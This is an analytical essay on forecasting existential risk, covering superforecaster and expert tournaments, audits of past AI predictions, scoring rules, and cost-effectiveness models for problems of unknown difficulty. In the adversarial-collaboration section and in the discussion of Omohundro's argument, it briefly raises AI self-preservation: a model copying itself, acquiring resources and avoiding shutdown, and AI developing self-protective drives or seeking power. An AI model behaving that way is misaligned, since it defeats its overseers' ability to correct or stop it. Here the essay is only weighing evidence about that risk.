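All these figures may also depend heavily on how people express small probabilities. In a separate survey of the public, FRI found that people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. An FRI employee thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, because the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that even a much weaker effect could change the results by a factor of a thousand. Karger acknowledged in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*,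 that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

### Eight weeks between sceptics and the concerned

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes two groups of 11 people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI specialists. The concerned group were specialists recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

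The groups had eight weeks to read, argue online and hold video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
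| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group changed its estimates more, but not necessarily because of the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

This result weakens the explanation that people in the tournament failed to agree because they hadn't engaged properly. By the end, both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and they had talked by video. More time might still have helped, but Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

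FRI also asked the participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk. They mostly looked for ones that would resolve by 2030. FRI illustrates a useful crux with someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

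0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The average has to equal her current estimate. If she expected the evidence to lower it on balance, she should have lowered it already.

The question that would do most to bring the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would become less worried if years of progress went by without such a finding. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

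Most other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group would have been swayed most by progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and the sceptics by lethal technologies or real examples of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The near-term economic effects of AI, a common subject of public argument, wouldn't have changed many minds in either group. Both groups would have found it highly informative to learn whether their own peers would change their minds.

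The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of them, and the concerned gave 40%. They differed most on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

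FRI changed both the period and the list of bad outcomes in the thousand-year question, so it is hard to know how much each change contributed to the agreement. A sceptic who gave 30% may have been thinking mostly of misery, not extinction. Still, many sceptics didn't find their low estimates reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The groups' forecasts rested on different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group began from what happened to many large mammals after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent competitor to be just as dangerous to us. Both groups appealed to a base rate, but they disagreed about which past cases are comparable to advanced AI.

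### A standing panel

The tournament's forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. FRI has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts repeatedly so that researchers can see how their forecasts change. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. The survey used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence, which required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

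The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. An expert who held both median views would therefore give it a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. In 2022, superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction, but here they expected the technology slightly sooner.

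## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but researchers have checked some shorter-term forecasts, including predictions about AI dating back to the 1950s and answers to 38 of the tournament's questions. None of these was about extinction. They show how well people have forecast easier things, and it is hard to know how much of that skill carries over to forecasting extinction.

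### Scoring a forecast

The Good Judgment Project ranked people by Brier score, the average squared error of their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives four events chances of 90%, 60%, 20% and 10%, and only the first two happen. Her score is

(0.1² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1²) / 4 = 0.055

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

A forecaster can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. If she believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Claiming certainty would worsen it to 0.30, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper".

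Calibration alone doesn't earn a good score. Suppose it rains in a town on 20 days out of 100. One forecaster says 20% every day. Another says 50% on 40 of the days, including all the wet ones, and 0% on the other 60. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores better, at 0.10 against 0.16, because she can tell some dry days from wet ones, a skill called discrimination.

The Brier score is nearly useless for judging forecasts of very rare events. If humanity survives to 2100, the tournament's median forecasts of extinction, 1% from superforecasters and 6% from experts, will score 0.0001 and 0.0036. One ordinary question could easily produce a far larger difference. The superforecasters' median also made survival only about 1.05 times as likely as the experts' did (0.99 / 0.94), so survival would be little evidence in favour of the lower figure.

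An alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If an event occurs, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 4.6 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 6.9, while their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998). The logarithmic score therefore penalizes a careless "one in a thousand" much more heavily than a "one in a hundred", but only after the event has happened.

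A long list of resolved questions may also contain less information than it seems to. Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* gives the example of a set of questions on which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a particular type of mpox before 2025. The answers depended largely on whether the disease would spread or stay contained, so a forecaster who got all 15 right may have been right only about that.

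### Predictions of human-level AI since 1950

FHI's first review of old forecasts was about AI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had compiled from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for machines with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the middle of any range, so that they could be compared.

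Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about the dates people predict for AI. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from their own deaths. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it. The second theory, that people always predict AI is about twenty years away, fit the predictions better. Of the predictions they classed as expert, 21 of 62 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

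Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the dates experts predicted for AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. People cited this result for years, but it came from misreading a spreadsheet column. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the data did not record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each prediction was reached, and "expert authority" was one possible entry. An AI researcher who based a prediction on a model therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, was in both groups.

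Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had warned about this kind of error in risk calculations four years before the audit.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictor's actual field.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
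| Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. So experts do disagree with outsiders, but that doesn't show they are more accurate. AGI researchers, like people who work on AI risk, may have chosen their field because of what they already believed.

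In *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts cleaned and reanalysed the data. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. After these removals and a few additions, 65 predictions remained, down from 95. Among predictions made since 2000, the median year by which AI would be more likely than not was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though the groups had only 13 and 16 people. The reanalysis also counted against the Maes-Garreau law, since the correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait was almost exactly zero.

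The six predictions in the dataset from before 1980 are well known for their optimism. All of them gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. They may not represent the whole field at the time, because people who announce a date in public are a biased sample of those who have an opinion. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the six with an early survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie, whose 63 respondents were apparently more pessimistic. In later data too, survey respondents tended to give dates about a decade later than similar people did in public statements.

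These results show less about accuracy than the audit's title suggests. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so the 15 failures were necessarily predictions with early dates. The waiting times alone don't show who was wrong either, because a forecast of "twenty years" was certainly mistaken if made in 1960 but may not have been if made in 2010.

The better argument against trusting AI predictions is that they are spread over about a century, so most must be wrong by decades whatever happens. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) accepts this but adds that the predictions could still be fairly informative as a group, though with a bias towards early dates. That seems right, and people already use surveys of AI researchers in much the same way, giving more weight to the average than to any one answer.

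### Rules for judging a prediction

Armstrong and Sotala also gave reasons, independent of the spreadsheet, to expect poor forecasts. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task is repetitive, when it divides into parts and, above all, when they quickly learn whether they were right. Predicting the first human-level AI is a one-off task with no feedback.

Armstrong and Sotala proposed several tests for such forecasts, the first of which is to extract a checkable claim. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument holds that a computer running a program could behave as if it understood language without understanding anything. No behaviour could refute this. Armstrong and Sotala suggested a related claim that can be checked, that a project starting from modified human brains is more likely to produce something that seems conscious than one starting from algorithms. Searle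 might reject this version, but people who disagree would at least have something to look for.

Another test is whether a forecast depends on hard work or on new ideas. Managers can often estimate how long a large but familiar job will take if other people are doing it. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since the 19th century. Many people who predicted AI from the growth of computing power assumed hard work would be enough, without showing that no new ideas were needed. Armstrong and Sotala thought Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for brain emulation was one of the few forecasts that made this case convincingly. That judgment now looks generous, because gaps in data still hold emulation back.

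They suggested testing models that only extrapolate a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently in some way the model ignores, and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. Robin Hanson's model, which used the dates of past economic revolutions to predict the next one, did worse because it requires those revolutions to have been close to inevitable.

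*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) applied this toolbox to five cases: Searle's argument; the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped for major progress in a single summer; the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attacks on early AI research; Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*; and Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to develop the same drives, such as self-protection.

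"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" draws three main lessons: experts are generally overconfident, models do better than unaided judgement, and nearly every prediction should include more uncertainty. Its five cases were chosen because they were famous, so they can't establish how often experts are overconfident. They are more useful as practice in the paper's method, which anyone can apply to a new forecast before its date arrives.

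### The tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a cleaner test, because its organisers wrote the questions in advance and asked for probabilities. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those 38 covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons.

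Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about how well language models would do on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). A fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

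| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts assigned each actual outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This is evidence that the experts understood AI better, but its strength is closer to a factor of four than to the factor of about 65 produced by multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying them would require the questions to be independent. They are far from independent, since a single surprise about how fast language models would improve could account for most of the experts' advantage.

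Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. They expected green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, to become much cheaper by 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Their forecasts for machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air were even less accurate. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Adjusting all the forecasts to assume faster progress would have improved the ones about AI but made these worse.

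Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the middle of a class of 100 pupils and the third-lowest pupil.

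Individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about improbable events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

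This makes it hard to use track records to settle the argument about extinction. A rule of always forecasting no change will look excellent until a change comes, and an existential catastrophe would be the largest change possible. FRI divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their views on risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

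The experts' better record on AI is relevant to one part of the disagreement over their higher estimate of extinction from it, because people who underestimate the pace of progress will probably also expect dangerous systems too late. However, the two groups' estimates of extinction still differed by a factor of six when both assumed that transformative AI would arrive by 2070. A system's score on a mathematics test also doesn't show whether it would kill anyone. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

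### Milestones in the surveys of AI experts

The surveys of AI researchers asked about narrower achievements as well as human-level machines. In 2016, the median respondent expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving a truck by 2027. By early 2023, chatbots were writing essays good enough to worry teachers, so that milestone probably came a few years early. The translation forecast is harder to judge because quality varies greatly between languages. The date for trucks has not yet passed.

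In the 2023 survey, respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a popular musician's new song, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents in 2026 can plausibly build the website and fine-tune the model, again ahead of the forecast date.

If median dates are well calibrated, half of the events should come early, so these early arrivals are not necessarily forecasting errors. The milestones that can be checked are also a biased sample. An early arrival can be counted at once, while a late one may take decades to confirm, so ten years after any survey, most of the resolved milestones will be ones that came sooner than expected. The tournament's benchmark questions avoid much of this bias because they asked about scores on dates fixed in advance.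 Their results point in the same direction, so researchers do seem to have underestimated recent progress in AI, at least on tasks that consist of text.

The survey's wording makes its forecasts difficult to audit formally. Respondents had to say when a task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. If no laboratory tried a task, nobody can observe whether one could have done it.

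In February 2026 FRI published the results of a survey wave in which it asked LEAP, its standing expert panel, when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that FRI's summary lost the nuance of its full report, and that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the matter.

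In July FRI claimed that AI models had matched superforecasters, and that one AI system had for the first time ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters with the market price instead. Forecasters are given the current price on these questions, so anyone can do fairly well by copying it. As of 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions had scored worse than the price. With so many forecasters, a few should beat the price by luck, and Dominus found none that had beaten it by more than luck would explain. The AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This analysis suggests they may be level on these questions because neither adds much to the price.

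### The 2008 survey so far

Almost every question in FHI's 2008 survey is about disasters before 2100, so it can be settled early only if the disaster happens. Two now look settled. Participants gave a 98% chance that wars would kill at least a million people in total, and the wars in Syria, Ethiopia, Ukraine and elsewhere have done so. They gave a 60% chance that a natural pandemic would kill a million, and COVID-19 deaths passed that number in September 2020.

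COVID-19 is hard to score because the survey listed natural and engineered pandemics separately, giving the engineered kind 30%. If the virus spread to people from animals, the natural pandemic in the forecast has happened. If scientists had modified the virus and it escaped, the engineered one has happened and the natural forecast is still unresolved. An unmodified virus that leaked from a laboratory would fit neither category well. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin. The Brier score would be 0.16 for spread from animals and 0.49 for an engineered virus, so the survey's apparent error could triple depending on the answer.

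The timing is informative whichever row is right. A 60% chance over 92 years corresponds to a steady risk of about 1% a year, and 30% corresponds to about 0.4%. Together they imply only a 15% chance that a pandemic of either kind would kill a million people within the first 12 years, as one did. This is weak evidence that participants' estimates for pandemics of this size were too low, because an event with a 15% chance is not very surprising. It is even weaker evidence about their estimates for human extinction, since most pandemics that kill a million people come nowhere near killing everyone.

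### Forecasts over 25 years

Few forecasts are both old enough and clear enough to test forecasting skill over decades. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that many historical forecasts are too vague to judge. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of long-range forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from, partly for the same reason. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if the agency that measured the quantity stops measuring it.

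The best evidence comes from a side project in which Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists, in 1988 and 1997, to estimate probabilities over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored their answers after the last of those periods ended in 2022.

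The questions were about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a fair chance of being right. They left out very unlikely candidates such as Iceland. Of the countries on the proliferation lists, 12% acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years, and 23% of the listed borders changed.

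| Average over all three periods | Specialists' Brier score | Generalists' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes of border | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Proliferation specialists were clearly better forecasters than generalists, and their advantage did not come just from predicting proliferation more often. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Over 10 and 25 years, they also comfortably beat a rule based on the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

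Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Border questions were harder for everyone, and errors on them grew about 2.5 times as fast with each extra year. So how quickly forecasts lose accuracy depends on the subject and on whether knowledge of that subject helps with prediction.

A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures discrimination separately. For nuclear proliferation, this is how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that acquired nuclear weapons than to one that did not. Over 25 years, specialists did so 97% of the time and generalists 89%. The specialists' lead widened as the period got longer. For borders, the highest figure was 86%, over five years.

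These numbers are impressive for people who spent about a minute on each country, but they rest on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The 1988 forecasts came from 13 people, four of them specialists, and the 1997 forecasts came from 34. Tetlock and colleagues themselves described the exercise as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

The result is also hard to use for existential risk, because nearly all the disagreement about extinction is within the lowest step of the answer scale. The scale went up in steps of 10%, and the organisers told people to round down to zero if the true figure seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Someone who thought an event had a 4% chance therefore gave the same answer, and got the same score, as someone who thought it had a 1 in 10,000 chance. About 65% of all answers were zero.

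Within those limits, a good record justifies some trust in a person's long-range forecasts. If she has forecast a slow-moving subject well for five or ten years, and there are past cases to learn from, it is reasonable to prefer her 25-year forecast to an outsider's. Averaging the forecasts of several such people is better still, and in Tetlock's data averaging helped most over the longest period. But extinction has no past cases, and no one has shown good discrimination on anything like it.

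Nuclear war lies somewhere between the two. In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, over periods of up to a century.

| Within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have the better scores so far, because nobody has used such a weapon. But 25 years of peace was only about 1.09 times as likely under their 11% forecast as under the others' 18%. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else if a war had broken out before 2007. They recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes because it penalises forecasters more heavily for dismissing one that then happens.

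The specialists' answers were also more consistent with each other. They put the risk at 5% per decade, which compounds to 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, over a century, matching the figure they gave. The others put it at 13% per decade, which compounds to 75%, but they said 42%. They may have expected the danger to fall, or they may not have worked out how quickly a small risk accumulates. This is a reason to trust the specialists' reasoning more, but it doesn't change the forecast for 2097, because the two groups gave almost the same answer for that year.

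## Using rough numbers to set priorities

Researchers and funders have to decide what to work on long before anyone can check their forecasts of catastrophe. FHI tried to rely on comparisons that would hold even if the numbers were badly wrong. In his history of the institute, Sandberg calls this "quantitative methods for qualitative insight". When one factor is many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger than another, even very uncertain estimates can show which matters more.

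Suppose an analyst expects one project to save 10 million years of life and another to save 1,000, and either estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 30. At worst, the first project saves about 333,000 years and the second 30,000, so the first is still better. If the estimates were 10,000 and 1,000, the worst case would be about 333 years against 30,000, so the analyst couldn't be sure which project was better. The ranking is safe only if the ratio between the estimates is larger than the two error factors multiplied together, which here is 900.

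Sandberg adds that in many fields the best action may be worth many times as much as the second best. It then makes sense to spend a lot on finding out which is better, up to half the difference in value. That limit could come from the case of someone who can't tell two actions apart. She will pick the worse one half the time, so on average she loses half the difference. She should therefore give up to 450 to learn which is better if the actions are worth 1,000 and 100, but at most 5 if they are worth 110 and 100.

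### "Astronomical Waste"

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) used this kind of reasoning to compare faster technological progress with safer progress. He first estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10^13 stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain needs at most about 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 simulated minds and the whole supercluster could support 10^38. Each century of delay in settling it therefore means losing about 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 a second.

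Readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person can use Bostrom's more cautious estimate. If 10 billion biological humans lived around each star, the loss would still be more than 10^13 lives a second. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 10^16, but his argument depends only on both being huge.

It seems to follow that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should speed up technology above all else. Bostrom argued that this is a mistake, because a catastrophe could prevent the settlement altogether. If the settled future would last T years, a delay of d years loses a share d/T of it, while lowering existential risk by r saves a share r. The two are equal when

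d = r × T

Galaxies last for billions of years. Over one billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding a 10-million-year delay in technology. Realistic policies delay technology by years or decades, so Bostrom concluded that even a slight effect on risk outweighs any effect on speed. He simplified the utilitarian's goal to "Minimize existential risk!"

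*Existential Risks* had already proposed a similar rule of thumb, which was to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. People can then compare actions by how likely each is to avoid disaster, without working out how good each possible future would be.

Bostrom's preference for safety over speed holds even if the estimate of T is far off. If the future lasts only a million years, reducing risk by one percentage point is still worth a delay of 10,000 years. The rule is less helpful for deciding whether to slow down a particular technology, because waiting has risks of its own. With T at one billion years, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total risk by more than 1 in 100 million. But if nuclear arsenals have even a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending human history, and the technology would have removed that danger,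 waiting ten years adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is a thousand times that threshold. The decision then depends on comparing two uncertain risks, which can't be estimated from the number of stars in the supercluster.

The argument also depends on the ethical views that additional happy lives add value and that distance in time makes little difference. On a "person-affecting" view, by contrast, extinction is bad only for people who already exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom calculated that extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people alive at the time, or 240 billion years in total. He thought this comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so on this view reducing the risk is very important but doesn't automatically come first.

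He added that if there is even a 1% chance that some people alive today will live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxy, the person-affecting view also implies very large stakes. That view then favours speed as well as safety, since those people have to survive until the technology arrives.

According to the online encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually use the phrase to mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, not the loss from expanding late.

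### Problems of unknown difficulty

A funder who accepts that a problem is important still needs to know how much an extra million dollars would help. For many research problems, nobody knows even roughly how hard they are to solve. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at FHI, published a model for these cases.

Cotton-Barratt assumed that each problem has a fixed difficulty D, the total spending at which somebody solves it. He suggested that people count as ignorant of D if they can't name any tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million, that has more than a 30% chance of containing it.

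To represent this ignorance, he used a log-uniform prior, which gives every tenfold range between a lowest plausible cost a and a highest plausible cost b the same probability. The chance that D is below some level of spending C is the share of the range already covered, measured in logarithms:

P(success by C) = ln(C/a) / ln(b/a)

Raising spending from C to C′ therefore adds

ln(C′/a) / ln(b/a) − ln(C/a) / ln(b/a) = ln(C′/C) / ln(b/a)

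Suppose a cure for some disease could cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion. The range covers a factor of 10,000, whose natural logarithm is 9.2. Doubling total spending from $10 million to $20 million adds 0.69/9.2, or 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success. Doubling it from $1 billion to $2 billion also adds 7.5 points, but costs a hundred times as much.

| Plausible cost of success (a to b) | Added by doubling total spending |
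|---|---|
| $1 million to $100 million | 15 points |
| $1 million to $10 billion | 7.5 points |
| $1 million to $1 trillion | 5 points |
| $1 to $1 trillion | 2.5 points |

The benefit of doubling spending depends only on the ratio of b to a, provided that spending stays between them. Multiplying the upper limit by 100, from $10 billion to $1 trillion, reduces that benefit only from 7.5 points to 5. The model is therefore useful for rough comparisons, because the upper limit is the hardest number to guess and has little effect on the answer.

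These probabilities apply before the work starts. A funder who has already spent C without success knows that D is greater than C, so she should replace a with C in the denominator. If the cure still hasn't arrived after $1 billion, doubling the total spent has a 0.69/2.3, or 30%, chance of finding it. The chance is this high because of the assumption that $10 billion will certainly be enough. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that some problems turn out to be impossible.

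An alternative is the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under it, a further doubling of spending has the same chance of success however much people have already spent. But the funder then has to choose a number that determines how fast the chance of high costs falls, and Cotton-Barratt thought most people would find that harder than naming an upper limit. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why anyone should expect difficulty to follow a Pareto distribution, and whether there were real examples to test the model on. The model is a reasonable way to represent ignorance about difficulty, but it will have little evidence behind it until someone checks it against a large set of solved problems.

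*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) uses the same formula to warn campaigners. Suppose the best guess is that a problem will cost $100 million to solve, the rest of the world will spend $80 million, and a new campaign could add $40 million. Anyone who treats the $100 million as certain will think the campaign determines whether the problem is solved. If the cost could be anything from $1 million to $10 billion, the campaign raises the chance of solving it by ln(120/80)/9.2, or 4.4 percentage points.

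Cotton-Barratt replied that single best guesses can also make people too pessimistic. If the best guess had been $1 billion, the campaign would have looked useless, but with the same wide range it would still have added 4.4 points.

### From difficulty to cost-effectiveness

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, turned these probabilities into a value per dollar. He assumed that other people are already working on the problem, so extra money mostly brings the solution forward. In its simplest form, the expected benefit of one more dollar is

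(p × B) / (R × ln(y/z))

Here B is the yearly benefit of a solution, and R is what the world now spends on the problem each year. z is what the world has spent so far, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y.

His example was nuclear fusion. He guessed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, current spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's total. These guesses give about $22 of benefit per dollar. If success needed 10,000 times today's total, the figure would fall only to $11. But if he had overestimated the yearly benefit by a factor of 100, the return would be 22 cents per dollar, and the research would lose money.

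Cotton-Barratt noticed that the formula closely matches a checklist that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours use to rate causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale corresponds to B, neglectedness to 1/R, and tractability to p / ln(y/z). He hadn't set out to reproduce the checklist and took the match as some evidence that it is robust. Because of the logarithm, the formula implies that tractability usually matters less than the other two factors. The exception is a problem that nobody can solve, such as building a perpetual motion machine, for which p is close to zero.

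He then invited others to use the formula, in *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*. He estimated that anti-ageing research costs about $110 for each extra year of healthy life, which he thought slightly worse than the best existing health programmes. His estimate for an earlier talk was about a hundred times better, and he supposed he "must have been in a more optimistic mood". We can't use a comparison that depends on the analyst's mood to choose between anti-ageing research and malaria nets, though it may still show that a cause is worth a closer look.

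Multiplying separate averages for scale and tractability can also give a badly wrong estimate when the two are related. finm describes a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by coin toss. One pays $1,000 but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being solved, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. Multiplying the average reward of about $500 by the average chance of success of about 50% values an attempt at about $250. An attempt is really worth about $1, because the large reward is available only when the puzzle is nearly impossible. Catastrophic risks may be similar if the worst ones are also the hardest to prevent.

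FHI also applied the idea of diminishing returns to the choice among risks. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early. More people will probably work on these risks later, so each person's work will add less. On the logarithmic model, $1 million added to a field that has spent $1 million does as much good as $100 million added after it has spent $100 million. Early work is also the only work that helps if the danger arrives sooner than expected.

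Some later work drops the assumption that money steadily uncovers the answer. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who has to think of approaches and divide limited effort among them. A failure may mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard, and this uncertainty changes the best way to search. Cotton-Barratt's model can't represent the choice of how to divide effort, since it treats every dollar as the same.

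### The price of protection from engineered pandemics

Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who both worked at FHI, applied order-of-magnitude reasoning to biological weapons in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). No bioweapon has come close to causing extinction, so they estimated the risk in three ways and checked whether the conclusion changed.

The first estimate reused the medians from FHI's 2008 survey, 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one.

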